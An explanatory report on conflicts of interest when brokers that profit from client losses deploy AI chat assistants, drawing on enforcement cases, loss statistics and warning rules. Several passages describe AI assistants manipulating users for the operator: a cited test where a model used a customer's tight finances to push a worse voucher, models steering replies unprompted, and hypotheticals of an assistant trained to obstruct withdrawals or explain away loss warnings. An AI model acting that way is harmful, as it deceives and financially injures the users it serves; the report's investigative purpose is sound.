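# AI assistants deployed by firms that profit from user losses

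## How a firm can profit when its customers lose

Some firms earn more when their customers lose money, trade too often or stay too long. Retail brokers are the best-documented example. Such firms can now use AI assistants to deal with customers, as many other kinds of businesses already do. Third-party chatbot plugins alone were on more than 10,000 websites, according to an earlier count cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

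Suppose a client of an online broker has lost $600 in a week betting on the price of gold. The client asks in the chat window on the broker's site whether to keep trading, and gets a friendly, fluent reply. But the broker took the other side of every bet, so it now has the $600. If the client stops, the broker gives up whatever it would have made from the client's bets the next week.

The *Report on Retail OTC Leveraged Products* (2018), from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, describes firms in this market as typically the counterparty, or other side, to their clients' trades. A counterparty gains what the client loses and pays what the client wins, unless it passes the risk on by hedging. For example, a broker whose client has bet on gold rising can buy gold, or an equivalent contract, in the wider market. If gold then falls, the broker gains from the client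 and loses the same amount on its own purchase. According to IOSCO, some firms hedge trade by trade or up to a limit they choose, while others keep the full risk.

### The products and the parties

A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no question, typically whether a price will be above or below some level at a set time, which may be only minutes away. A client who is right receives a fixed amount, however far the price moves, and one who is wrong loses all or nearly all of the stake. The definition in German regulator BaFin's *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019) covers cash-settled derivatives that pay either a predetermined fixed amount or zero.

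A contract for difference (CFD) pays the amount by which an asset's price changes between the contract's opening and closing. It stays open until one party closes it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes it as a way to bet on a price without owning the asset.

CFDs usually come with leverage, which lets a client hold a position larger than the money they put down. A client who puts down $5,000 at 20:1 leverage holds a $100,000 position, so a 1% fall in the price costs $1,000, a fifth of the deposit. Leverage multiplies charges too, because the broker bases them on the $100,000, not the $5,000. Before the European Union capped leverage, some providers offered retail clients up to 500:1, according to *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. At that level, a 0.2% price move against the client loses the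 whole deposit.

An AI model's developer is the company that trains it. The operator is the business that deploys an assistant built on the model, here the broker, and the user is the person typing, here the broker's client. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the assistant receives before the conversation and that the user normally does not see.

One sentence in that prompt can bias the advice toward the operator's interest. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no commercial instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. The researchers, not a real airline, wrote that instruction.

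### What one binary option costs the client

The SEC, the US securities regulator, accuses Spot Option, an Israeli binary options platform, of fraud. Its *Complaint* (2021) reproduces a screen from the platform that shows the terms of one bet. The client stakes $25 on whether the Dubai stock index will be above or below 2,099.73 half an hour later, and either makes a profit of $19 or loses the $25.

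Suppose a client stakes $25 on each bet, gains $19 if the guess is right, and loses the stake if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance of guessing right, the average result of a bet, in dollars, is 19*p* − 25(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* = 25/44, so the client must be right 56.8% of the time to break even. A client who is right half the time loses an average of $3 a bet, or 12% of the stake.

These terms were not unusual for the platform. The SEC alleges that Spot Option typically paid a profit of 70% to 85% on right guesses and took 90% to 100% of the stake on wrong ones. Depending on the terms, a customer would have to guess right 51.4% to 58.8% of the time to break even, and one who guessed right half the time would lose an average of 2.5% to 15% of the stake.

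Repeated betting makes a loss close to certain. On the $25 terms, a coin-toss client has about a 38% chance of being ahead after 10 bets, about 10% after 100, and less than one in 100,000 after 1,000. ESMA likewise says that binary options have a negative expected return by design, so the more positions investors take, the more likely they are to lose overall. The SEC alleges that one Spot Option account manager told a partner firm that clients' total bets should reach seven to ten times their deposits, because that way people "lose their money very fast". At an average loss of 12% of each stake, clients would lose their whole deposit, on average, once their bets totalled 8.3 times that deposit, which is within that range.

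So an assistant on a binary options site could harm the user just by encouraging one more bet, in either direction, without giving bad predictions. With CFDs, by contrast, a position opened at random at a fair market price roughly breaks even on average before charges, so the broker's gain has to come from the charges or from clients who choose and time their trades badly.

### A profit formula for a broker

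The two sources of income fit in one line:

profit = (1 − *h*)*L* + *fV*

Here *L* is the client's trading loss before charges (negative if the client wins), *h* is the share of the position that the broker hedges, *V* is the volume traded, and *f* is the fee rate. The fee rate combines several charges. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of contracts for difference providers’ provision of price and value* looked at spreads (the gap between a broker's buying and selling price), commissions, and the funding charge for holding positions overnight.

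In the earlier example, a $100,000 position falls by 1%, so the client loses $1,000 on the trade. At a fee rate of 0.05%, the client also pays a $50 fee.

| Share hedged (*h*) | Gain from the loss | Gain from the volume | Broker's profit | Client's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $50 | $550 | $1,050 |
| 1 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $1,050 |

The table leaves out the cost of hedging. If hedging costs the broker *c* per dollar hedged, its margin on volume falls from *f* to *f* − *hc*, which is still positive if the broker charges clients more than it pays for hedging.

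A fully hedged broker does not profit from a client's losses, so it has no stake in whether gold goes up or down, but it still earns more if the client in the chat window decides to keep trading. BaFin's order exempts certain longer-dated binary options whose provider earns nothing beyond disclosed charges. It therefore addresses the profit a firm makes when clients lose, while still allowing it to earn more when they trade more.

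Listed brokers earn much more from charges to customers than from customers' trading losses. *Preliminary Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), from the London-listed broker Plus500, reports customer income of $739.4 million from spreads, overnight charges and commissions, and a loss of $9.8 million on customers' trading positions. Those positions produced a gain of $44.0 million for the company in 2024, and it expects the item to stay "broadly neutral over time". For the first half of 2026, AJ Bell's *Plus500 backs guidance as posts record sales after "outstanding" half* (2026) gives customer income of $460.8 million and trading income of $441.8 million, which implies that the firm lost about $19 million on customers' positions.

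iFOREX, a smaller broker, is the counterparty to every client trade and uses no external hedging, yet about nine-tenths of its gross income came from charges. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) lists $47.8 million from spreads, $11.6 million from overnight charges and $6.0 million from clients' positions, before subtracting $16.8 million in client bonuses.

Matching is probably part of the explanation. When one client bets on gold rising and another bets the same amount on it falling, the two positions cancel out for the firm, which charges both clients a spread. Matching lowers the firm's risk, but the firm still stands to gain from an individual client's mistakes, because it keeps the difference if one client starts making worse decisions and the other does not.

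A firm can also change the share it hedges. IG, another large British broker, matches client trades internally and hedges the excess. In a filing quoted in Finance Magnates' *IG Group Is Taking More Risk*, the company says it "increased our risk appetite in respect of market risk". Its average value at risk, the daily loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, was £4.5 million over the last seven months of 2025, up from £3.5 million in the previous financial year. This increase in net exposure doesn't show that IG wants its clients to lose. But a client who chats with a partly hedged broker has no practical way to know what *h* is on a given day.

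### Five ways to gain, from the most direct to the least

Brokers are one example of an operator that can gain from harm to its users. The ways operators can do this differ mainly in how directly the harm becomes income.

| How the operator earns | What harm to the user brings in | Strength of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| As counterparty | Up to $1 for each $1 the user loses | Strongest, and falls as hedging rises |
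| By a share of losses or net deposits | A set percentage of each $1 lost or kept from withdrawal | Strong, but smaller per dollar |
| By fees on activity | A small fraction of each $1 traded, whether the user wins or loses | Moderate: the harm lies in trading too much |
| By commission on what it recommends | A payment when the user accepts, whether or not the product suits | Varies with how much worse the product is than the alternative |
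| By time and attachment | More revenue the longer the user stays | Loosest, and the hardest to measure |

ESMA described both unhedged CFD providers and sellers of binary options as having interests in "direct conflict" with those of their investors. The conflict is sharper with binary options because the provider typically sets the price at the start and determines the payment at expiry, and a tiny shift in the final price can turn a winning bet into a losing one.

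Firms and staff paid a share of net deposits, meaning deposits minus withdrawals, have a slightly different incentive. The SEC alleges that Spot Option generally charged its partner firms a monthly percentage of net deposits, and that its template for their call centres included staff commission on the same basis. Net deposits are higher when clients lose everything, because they have nothing left to withdraw. They are also higher when a client is talked out of withdrawing money, so someone on this commission gains by obstructing a withdrawal even if the client never trades again.

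Activity fees are the third most direct way for a firm to profit when its clients lose, although at Plus500 and iFOREX they bring in far more than client losses do. The conflict of interest is milder because a trade can be in the client's interest, and because a client who loses everything stops paying fees. Long-standing clients matter to both firms. People who had been on the platform for more than three years generated over 68% of iFOREX's 2025 revenue, and those who had traded with Plus500 for more than five years generated about half of its revenue from CFDs and similar products.

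A broker has some reason to keep its clients solvent, but perhaps not a strong one. iFOREX spent $695 to acquire each new client in 2025 and earned $1,746 per active client that year. If new clients bring in anything close to the average, the firm recovers that cost within a year, even if they then leave. Many do leave. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026), a review of 52 CFD issuers by the Australian regulator, found that 67% of new retail clients who began trading in the first quarter of the 2023–24 financial year had stopped by the end of that year.

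ASIC also found that clients who traded more were more likely to lose money. After fees, 64% of the retail clients with the fewest open positions lost money, compared with 76% of those who averaged more than 50 a month. Before fees, the shares were 59% and 70%, so fees alone cannot explain the gap. Frequent traders may differ from other clients in ways that make losses more likely, or the extra trades may cause the losses, and this kind of data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

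A clearer example of harm through fees comes from Australia, where some issuers offered clients a discount on the required deposit if they held bets on both a rise and a fall in the same asset. Equal and opposite positions cannot make or lose money overall when the price moves, but the client still pays spreads and overnight charges. The discounts broke ASIC's rules, and 28 issuers refunded more than A$36 million. In the formula, *L* was close to zero on the matched part of those positions, and the harm came through *fV*.

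Commission gives the operator a financial interest in what the user chooses, but the choice need not be bad for the user. The airline's voucher leaves the customer $270 worse off than the refund would, while another recommendation might cost the customer nothing. CFD brokers also pay commission to the websites and intermediaries that refer clients to them, and in Australia these clients did not fare worst. Among new retail clients, 65% of those who came through referrals lost money, compared with 71% of those who came through unpaid search and social media and 74% of those who came through paid online advertising. Differences in who responds to each channel probably explain much of the gap.

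Time and attachment come last because the link between the user's harm and the firm's income is so loose, not because the harm is necessarily small. A companion app that earns more from longer use earns that money whether or not the time did the user good. A broker's client can see a loss on an account statement, but no comparable record exists for hours or dependence.

### A conflict is not proof of misconduct

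A firm has a conflict of interest when it gains from something that harms the person it serves, whether or not it acts on that conflict. Licensed brokers may lawfully take the other side of their clients' trades, and iFOREX discloses that it does so. Spot Option's partners also took the other side. The SEC's case against Spot Option rests on allegations that it failed to disclose the arrangement properly, supplied sales scripts with false claims about earnings, and adjusted the platform against clients who won.

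Commercial plans for AI need the same careful reading. iFOREX intends to invest in automation and AI technology and, in the same passage, speaks of "engaging active clients with insight to encourage trading activity". An assistant built to that plan would openly serve the second term of the formula by encouraging trading. The plan is evidence of an incentive and of an intention to raise trading volume, but it is not evidence that any assistant has misled anyone.

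A single reply also wouldn't prove misconduct in the case of the client who lost $600 on gold. If the assistant recommends that the client keep trading, the broker may have instructed it to, or the model may have given poor advice without being told to. Jiang and colleagues found that, even with no commercial goal in the system prompt, nine open-source models steered customers towards the option under test in 13.9% of replies. To show misconduct, an investigator would need the broker's instructions to the assistant, internal messages about what those instructions were for, or a comparison between the deployed assistant's replies and those of the same model without the instructions.

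## What investigators found inside binary options and currency brokers

In several broker cases, investigators obtained the firm's call-centre scripts, pay formulas, customer settings and internal emails about individual clients. The conduct took place between 2009 and 2017, and human salespeople persuaded the clients. But the files show in unusual detail how a firm that profits from its clients' losses acts on that interest, and what evidence it leaves.

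### Spot Option's ready-made brokerage

Spot Option, the platform behind the $25 bet on the Dubai index, mostly stayed out of sight. It supplied other companies, which it called partners, with nearly everything they needed to sell binary options under their own brand names, and it claimed to have more than 300 partners. According to the SEC, it provided a website, the trading platform, customer-tracking software, card processing, staff training and a dedicated account manager. A partner could open for business in as little as four to six weeks. Vendors now sell brokers ready-made chat assistants in much the same way.

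Spot Option and its partners both did better when clients lost. The company used this as a selling point, telling prospective partners that the average investor lost 80% of their investment within five months. It also wrote scripts for its partners' call centres, which salespeople used to tell the public that most clients made thousands of dollars a month. Given what it told prospective partners, it is hard to believe that the company thought the scripts were true.

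The scripts also covered clients who were winning, wanted to withdraw money or had lost money. If a client had made 50% in two days, the salesperson was to calculate this as 600% a month and ask how much a $5,000 account would have made by now. Salespeople were to tell clients who wanted to withdraw money that this would reduce their chance of continuing to make "such an amazing income". They were to offer clients who had lost money a bonus, pitched as a way to recover part of the losses.

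Spot Option's founder and its president received regular reports on deposits, withdrawals, betting volume and client losses, and account managers held partners to targets. When one partner's clients bet only about four times their deposits in a month, Spot Option called the month "very bad" and told the partner to make its customers trade more. The company also wanted partners to keep at least 70% of the money that clients deposited. Partners as a group exceeded that target. From December 2014 to June 2016, clients withdrew only 18% to 25% of the amount they deposited each month. These figures cover all the partners, so they don't depend on the SEC having selected the worst brands.

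The most serious allegation is that Spot Option changed individual clients' odds. Its software gave each client a low, medium or high risk setting, which partners could ask to change. The high setting made a client's future bets more likely to lose. In November 2014 an employee told a partner that the system had already moved a winning client to the highest level, and added, "Let's hope he will keep trading." Another employee reported that a client had lost $621 in the six days since a similar change.

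Partners used the low setting to encourage clients to deposit more. One partner's employee asked for a client to have it until more money came in, and another wanted it for a client who seemed "loaded". In 2015 a partner asked Spot Option to take a client off high risk because the losses were starting to look bad.

The SEC doesn't explain what the settings did inside the software, but even a moderate change in the odds would have been worth a lot of money. On the terms of the $25 bet, a client who wins 60% of the time gains an average of $1.40 per bet, while one who wins 40% of the time loses an average of $7.40.

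Some of Spot Option's methods look more like ordinary product design. An internal analysis found that raising the default stake on certain options from $5 to $10 increased trading volume in them by 20%. The company's president, Ran Amiran, ordered the change. This didn't require lying to clients, and they could still choose another amount. But if every bet loses money on average, 20% more volume on the same terms increases clients' expected losses by 20%.

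The SEC (2021) put US investors' losses at more than $100 million when it announced the case, which never went to trial. Amiran settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Ran Amiran* (2021) ordered him to pay $199,873. Spot Option and its founder, Malhaz Pinhas Patarkazishvili, never responded to the complaint. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Final Judgment as to Malhaz Pinhas Patarkazishvili and Spot Option, Ltd* (2023) ordered the company to pay $140.6 million and the founder $87.6 million. These sums overlap because both include the same $56.5 million in profits and $17.9 million in interest. The SEC won this judgment by default, so nobody has argued in court over what the emails meant.

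### SpotFN's lessons and trading tips

SpotFN, one of Spot Option's partners, was tied to two websites that came closer to giving advice. In an earlier complaint, the SEC (2018) alleges that SpotFN's owner, Mark Suleymanov, took in at least $4 million from investors between 2012 and 2016. He also controlled BinaryAcademics.com, which sold educational materials, and AssetSignals.com, which sold trading signals, or tips on where prices were heading. Clients who were losing might well turn to such sites to improve. According to the SEC, Suleymanov used them to encourage more trades on SpotFN, which led to more losses. SpotFN gained whatever its clients lost, although its site told them that "your success is our success".

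SpotFN typically paid a profit of 70% to 80% on a winning bet and kept the whole stake on a losing one, so a client who won half the time lost an average of 10% to 15% of each stake. A client following tips that were right 55% of the time would still have lost an average of 1% to 6.5%.

SpotFN often credited bonus money to a client's account, sometimes without asking, and then refused withdrawals until the client had traded every bonus dollar thirty times. At an average loss of 10% to 15% per dollar staked, a client would expect to lose $3.00 to $4.50 for each bonus dollar before being allowed to withdraw. The table applies this to a client who deposits $1,000 and wins half of all bets.

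| Bonus | Money in the account | Bets required before a withdrawal | Average loss on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,100 | $3,000 | $300 to $450 |
| $250 | $1,250 | $7,500 | $750 to $1,125 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $15,000 | $1,500 to $2,250 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 to $4,500 |

With a $500 bonus, the average loss on the required bets is at least as large as the whole account. A lucky client could meet the requirement, but most would run out of money first. Larger bonuses are worse for the client. Spot Option's other partners used a similar rule, requiring clients to bet at least 25 times the bonus. Under these rules, even an accurate answer to "How do I withdraw my money?" would lead the client to place more losing bets.

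The SEC also alleges that Suleymanov adjusted win rates. Its main evidence is an email he sent in February 2016 to the company that had sold him the software. The email is close to a confession, if the SEC has quoted it fairly. He wrote that new clients got to see how easily they could win, but "once the funds are in, that setting gets adjusted to a loss for them".

The win rates in the complaint are much weaker evidence. The SEC cites a client who won only 38% of the time. With fair odds, about 6% of clients would do that badly or worse over 50 bets, and about 1% over 100. The complaint doesn't give the number of bets, and any firm with many clients will have some very unlucky ones.

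A better test would compare each client's results before and after a large deposit. Suppose a client wins 60 of 100 bets before the deposit and 40 of 100 after it. If the odds were even throughout, a drop that large would occur only about three times in a thousand. One such drop might be a coincidence, but the same drop across hundreds of accounts would not be. Clients couldn't have run this test because only the firm had the records for all the accounts. When SpotFN's websites went offline in early 2016, clients lost access even to their own trading histories.

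### FXCM's "No Dealing Desk"

FXCM was a registered US broker that offered ordinary currency trading and had more than 20,000 active retail accounts in 2016. Until about 2007, it mainly used an internal dealing desk, which set prices and held positions against clients. It then moved most clients to a service called "No Dealing Desk". FXCM promised that banks and other market makers (firms that quote prices and take the other side of trades) would compete for each client's trade, and that it would pass the trade on and earn a markup. In the profit formula, this meant hedging everything (*h* = 1) and making money from *fV*, its fees on volume.

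The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, found that FXCM had taken a share of the profits from trading against its own clients. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, FXCM hired a high-frequency trader in 2009 to build a program that would trade against its clients. The contract gave the trader 30% of the profits and FXCM 70%. In early 2010, FXCM's compliance staff warned that this might contradict the firm's marketing. FXCM then had the trader form a separate company, which the CFTC calls HFT Co., to run the program. FXCM lent HFT Co. $2 million interest-free and gave it free office space and the use of FXCM's servers.

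HFT Co continued to share its profits with FXCM, but the two firms disguised the payments as a fee on trading volume. HFT Co agreed to pay $21 for every $1 million it traded, which both sides thought came to about 70% of its profits. This implies that they expected a profit of about $30 per million. When profits fell well below that, they cut the payment to $16 per million. FXCM's invoices described the sums as "P&L", or profit and loss. The payments came to about $77 million between 2010 and 2014.

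A client had no realistic chance of noticing this in the prices, because at $21 per million, FXCM's share of a $100,000 trade was $2.10. The $77 million corresponds to between $3.7 trillion and $4.8 trillion of trades at the two rates.

In return for the payments, FXCM steered trades to HFT Co. HFT Co won every tie with another market maker and could see the others' quotes as they came in. For a time it could also hold an order briefly, then fill it at the price from the start or the end of the hold, whichever suited it better. This last privilege worked directly against clients, but FXCM also added a smaller markup to HFT Co's prices than to other firms', which may have made some trades cheaper. The CFTC doesn't estimate what the arrangement cost clients overall.

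FXCM's staff hid HFT Co's name. In 2011 FXCM published a diagram of the banks that filled its clients' trades. HFT Co, by far the largest of its market makers, appeared only under "All Others". When an internal list showed HFT Co's share of the volume, one employee asked whether to black it out, and another replied, "Good catch, put them as HFT 1".

In 2012 an anonymous post on a trading forum described the arrangement almost correctly, but said that FXCM owned HFT Co. FXCM denied this, which was true on paper because the trader owned all of HFT Co, but misleading about who got the profits.

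Direct questions from officials didn't work either. When the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, asked FXCM about HFT Co in 2013, the chief executive left out the financial ties. A compliance officer later described the trader as a former consultant who had worked mainly on "software coding".

FXCM settled without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC (2017) imposed a $7 million penalty, about a tenth of what HFT Co had paid FXCM, and the company and its two founders agreed to withdraw from registration permanently. The CFTC's findings carry more weight than allegations in a complaint, but FXCM never contested them at a hearing.

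### A conviction and an Australian judgment

Prosecutors had to meet a higher standard of proof against Lee Elbaz, the chief executive of Yukom, an Israeli company whose staff handled clients of BinaryBook and BigOption, two more brands on Spot Option's platform. According to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Israeli Company Sentenced to 22 Years in Prison*, staff claimed to represent clients' interests while the sites' owners profited from clients' losses. Staff also gave false names and qualifications and pretended to be working from London. They lied about their own pay incentives as well, according to the appeal judges' opinion in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Lee Elbaz*.

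In August 2019 a jury convicted Elbaz of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, and the judge later imposed a 22-year prison term. The appeals court upheld the conviction and prison term but struck down a $28 million restitution order because it extended beyond the victims of wire fraud within the United States (Justia, *US v. Lee Elbaz*, 2022).

Company insiders were crucial to this case. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options boss convicted of $145m fraud* (2019) reports that a whistleblower helped reporters expose Elbaz's role in 2016 and that prosecutors used some of that person's evidence. Four former employees who had pleaded guilty testified against Elbaz. They and a fifth employee received sentences of 4 to 14 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Lee Elbaz*.

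Yakov Cohen, one of Yukom's owners, also pleaded guilty, and the resulting civil settlement supports part of the case against Spot Option. In the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024), Cohen agreed to findings that about 95% of customers lost money and that the operation used risk settings against them. Staff typically put a customer on "low" to encourage deposits and on "high" to make the customer lose whatever was left. The findings bind only Cohen, who had to give up $7 million, but the account of the settings he accepted is very similar to the one Spot Option never answered.

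In Australia, ASIC sued AGM Markets, a licensed derivatives firm, and two companies that sold under its licence. The Federal Court found in 2020 that all three had engaged in systemic unconscionable conduct towards retail clients, and ordered penalties totalling A$75 million.

These cases don't show how common such conduct is. Regulators investigate firms they already suspect, and most of the firms here sold binary options without a licence or registration. Yukom's conduct doesn't establish that a broker like iFOREX, which discloses its conflict of interest, lies to clients on the phone. But FXCM and AGM Markets were authorised, and FXCM kept its arrangement going for years while supervised by a regulator. The number of prosecutions could therefore understate the problem among licensed brokers.

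New cases are still starting. In September 2026 Israel's securities regulator sent prosecutors a file on the suspected, and so far unproven, marketing of an unlicensed platform, Pocket Option, to Israelis (NEWSru.co.il, *Управление ценных бумаг передало в госпрокуратуру дело о незаконной торговле бинарными опционами*, 2026).

### The same records for an AI assistant

Most of the records that exposed these firms have an equivalent at a company that runs an AI assistant. The table's right-hand column lists places to look, not findings from these cases, where the salespeople were human.

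| Record in the broker cases | What it revealed | Equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre scripts | What the firm wanted clients to hear | System prompts, with every earlier version and its dates |
| Commission on deposits minus withdrawals | A reason for staff to obstruct withdrawals | The rewards used to train the model, and the pay of staff who manage it |
| The test of a higher default stake | That managers knew what the change would do | Logs of experiments on the assistant's wording and features |
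| Low and high risk settings | Different treatment for winners, losers and people with more to deposit | Customer segments, and the instructions attached to each |
| HFT Co's payments to FXCM | A share in client losses behind a promise of no conflict | Contracts with vendors and business partners, including any pay tied to deposits or trading |
| Ownership of the signal sites, and FXCM's backing of HFT Co | That apparently separate firms served the broker's interest | Ownership of the services that the assistant recommends |
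| Emails and performance reports | What managers knew and what they asked for | The same, including reports on how the assistant affects deposits and withdrawals |

System prompts are in one way better evidence than sales scripts, which salespeople may have ignored. A system prompt is part of the input to every conversation, so an investigator who has it and can still use the same model can generate new replies with and without the suspicious sentence. Earlier versions of the prompt and their dates also matter, because an operator can rewrite a prompt in seconds and the current version may show little about what a client was told last month.

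An operator could also influence an assistant without writing any such sentence. It could train a model on past chats, giving the highest scores to chats that ended with the client leaving money in the account. The model could then learn to talk people out of withdrawals, even though its system prompt would look harmless. Commission on net deposits gives human staff the same incentive without a script. To find the cause, an investigator would need the scoring rule and the training data.

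Experiment logs could be evidence of what an operator intended. A broker could test two versions of a chat reply, just as Spot Option tested two default stakes. If the broker logged deposits and trading volume but never clients' losses, that would suggest it was trying to increase deposits and trading. If it also logged losses and kept the version that increased them, the evidence of intent would be stronger.

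FXCM's case shows why an assistant's own records may not be enough to expose a false claim. If FXCM had run a chat assistant in 2011 and copied the claims from its website into the system prompt, the assistant would have told clients who asked that there were no conflicts of interest. The prompt would have contained no hidden commercial goal, and tests of the model would have found only that it repeated the company's claims. To discover the lie, someone would have had to compare the prompt with the HFT Co contract and the invoices.

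An assistant also leaves investigators with fewer potential witnesses. Everyone in Yukom's call centre who lied to clients knew something about the fraud, and several of them later described it in court. If software talks to clients instead, perhaps only a handful of people know its instructions. The written conversations can make up for some of the lost testimony. But SpotFN's clients lost their trading histories when the websites went down, and users could lose their chats in the same way unless someone other than the operator has a copy.

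## What loss figures and loss warnings show

Enforcement files describe a few firms in great detail. Account data can cover nearly every client of every licensed broker in a country, but they don't show what anyone told those clients.

The EU restricted CFDs in 2018 based on such data. ESMA drew on studies by national regulators, including those of Spain, France, Ireland, Poland and Britain, and found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money. Average losses per investor varied much more between studies, from €1,600 to €29,000.

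### Who lost money in Australia

ASIC collected more detailed figures on 195,386 retail clients for the year to June 2024. Of these, 68.4% lost money, 29.3% made a profit and 2.3% broke even. Those who lost money lost A$458 million in total, or about A$3,400 each, including A$73 million in fees. Those who profited made A$172 million after paying A$26 million in fees. Overall, retail clients lost A$286 million, of which A$186 million was from trades and A$100 million was fees.

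Plus500 and iFOREX, by contrast, earned far more from charges than from clients' trading losses. The spread may explain part of the difference. It is part of the price a client trades at, so some brokers may record it as a trading loss rather than a fee.

Fees turned a profit into a loss for 5% of retail clients. The share of clients who lost money after fees rose with activity, from 64% among the least active to 69% among those with five to ten open positions a month, 72% among those with ten to 50, and 76% among the most active. Fees added five or six percentage points to the loss rate at every level of activity, so they account for only about one point of the 12-point gap between the least and most active clients.

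ASIC also broke the results down by product, by the way clients placed their trades, and by how new clients reached the broker.

| Breakdown | Group | Retail clients | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Options CFDs | 8,079 | 85% |
| | Cryptocurrency CFDs | 61,424 | 69% |
| | Currency CFDs | 72,338 | 63% |
| | Share CFDs | 64,373 | 63% |
| | Index CFDs | 51,534 | 60% |
| Trading method | Copying another trader automatically | 26,243 | 67% |
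| | Trading by algorithm | 8,873 | 62% |
| | Letting another person trade the account | 121 | 53% |
| Source of new clients | Paid online advertising | 8,639 | 74% |
| | Unpaid search and social media | 6,794 | 71% |
| | Affiliates | 2,980 | 67% |
| | Referral by another client | 430 | 63% |
| | Introducing brokers | 437 | 50% |

Options CFDs are the outlier, combining the leverage of a CFD with that of an option, and ASIC said it was not clear who they were appropriate for. Most other products have loss rates below the overall 68% because a client can appear in several rows. For example, a client who makes $100 on shares and loses $500 on bitcoin counts as a winner in the shares row and a loser in the bitcoin row, but has lost money overall.

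### The EU loss warning

Since August 2018, CFD brokers in the EU have had to tell retail clients what percentage of the broker's own retail accounts lose money. ESMA (2018) prescribed the text of the full warning, which begins by describing CFDs as complex and warning of rapid losses because of leverage. Each broker then inserts its own percentage in the next sentence, for example "74% of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider". The last sentence asks readers to consider whether they understand the product and can afford the risk. An abbreviated version, for media other than web pages and durable documents, keeps the percentage and the question about affording the risk.

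Brokers recalculate the percentage every three months, using the previous 12 months. An account counts as losing if its total result on CFDs is negative after all charges, including gains and losses on open positions. For example, an account that has lost $300 on closed trades, is $350 ahead on an open one and has paid $80 in charges is down $30. It counts as losing, just as an account down $30,000 does. The calculation leaves out accounts that held no CFD during the year, and ignores deposits and withdrawals. A broker with no record yet must use the range from the national studies, 74% to 89%.

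The warning must accompany any communication about marketing, distributing or selling CFDs that a retail client can see. It must be prominent, in type at least as large as most of the text. In guidance that November, ESMA (2018) gave examples of good practice, such as a warning that stays on the screen while the client scrolls and reappears on later pages. Its examples of poor practice included a pop-up that appears only on the first visit and a warning under "FAQs" or "Disclaimers".

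Some advertising platforms limit the number of characters, and brokers told ESMA that even the abbreviated warning would not always fit. In October 2018, ESMA (2018) added a shorter one, which Mondaq (2018) gives as "[insert percentage per provider]% of retail CFD accounts lose money". A broker may use it only if the platform's standard terms rule out the longer versions, and the advertisement must link to the full warning.

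Other regulators have adopted similar warnings. The FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* requires British firms to state the percentage of their own retail accounts that lose money. According to a government reply in the Parliament of India, Indian brokers must tell clients at login that nine out of ten individual traders in futures and options lost money in the 2022 financial year. In Germany, BaFin planned a "seven out of ten" warning for turbo certificates, which are leveraged products similar to CFDs. It was due to take effect on 16 June 2026, according to FX News Group's *Germany's BaFin intervenes in Turbo certificates trading*.

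An AI assistant complicates all of these rules. ESMA's wording seems broad enough to cover a chat reply that promotes a CFD, but regulators designed the warning for pages and advertisements, where clients can't ask questions about it. Suppose a client reads that 74% of accounts lose money and asks the broker's assistant, "Does that include people like me?" The assistant could reply that most of the losers are beginners without a strategy. The warning would still be on the screen in the required type size, but the assistant would have given the client a reason to disregard it.

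### Whether the percentage changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence on whether loss percentages make people trade less. The closest studies measured understanding, hypothetical choices or small gambles.

Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, showed British adults a social media advert and a web page for a fictional CFD. Some saw the kind of risk warning then in use, while others saw proposed new versions. The new web page warning improved accuracy on two of three measures of risk understanding. The new advert warning made a difference on only one measure, and only when the web page had the old warning. The researchers did not measure trading.

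Warnings can also lead people to make worse choices. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *Blackbird’s alarm call or nightingale’s lullaby*, ran ten online experiments for the FCA with adverts for ten types of financial product, including CFDs. In the last two, participants were given a scenario that only one type of product suited. When the short adverts carried warnings or other balancing information, participants were 7% to 14% less likely to choose the most suitable product. They clicked on fewer adverts and so learned less about the alternatives. The researchers suggest that similar warnings may also make the products look alike. A broker's own loss percentage might avoid that problem because it differs between firms, but these experiments used more general statements such as "Your capital is at risk".

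Prompted by the EU warning, Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2024) tested behaviour more directly in *The salience of informed risk*. They gave 177 Italian business students ten choices each between a safer and a riskier lottery. The students could also leave and keep a small fixed sum. One group saw no warning, another saw one before starting, and a third saw it after every choice and could then change that choice.

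| Warning | Students | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 19.5% |
| Once, before starting | 53 | 18.8% |
| After every choice | 78 | 38.5% |

A single warning made no difference, but repeating it doubled the share who left. This matters because brokers often display the EU warning on their websites but not while clients are trading, as Santorsola and colleagues observe. However, only the third group had a chance to reconsider, which may have contributed to the effect. The researchers also assigned students to groups by the first letter of their surname, which is not quite random.

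A more serious problem is that leaving was a bad choice, so the experiment is poor evidence that repeated warnings improve behaviour, though it is decent evidence that they change it. Students who left kept 10 units of the experiment's currency, while anyone who stayed and always picked the safer lottery was certain of at least 40. The repeated warning doubled the share of students who settled for less money. It also seems to have unsettled those who stayed, since 25 of the remaining 48 switched back and forth between the safer and riskier lotteries, compared with 6 of 37 in the group without a warning.

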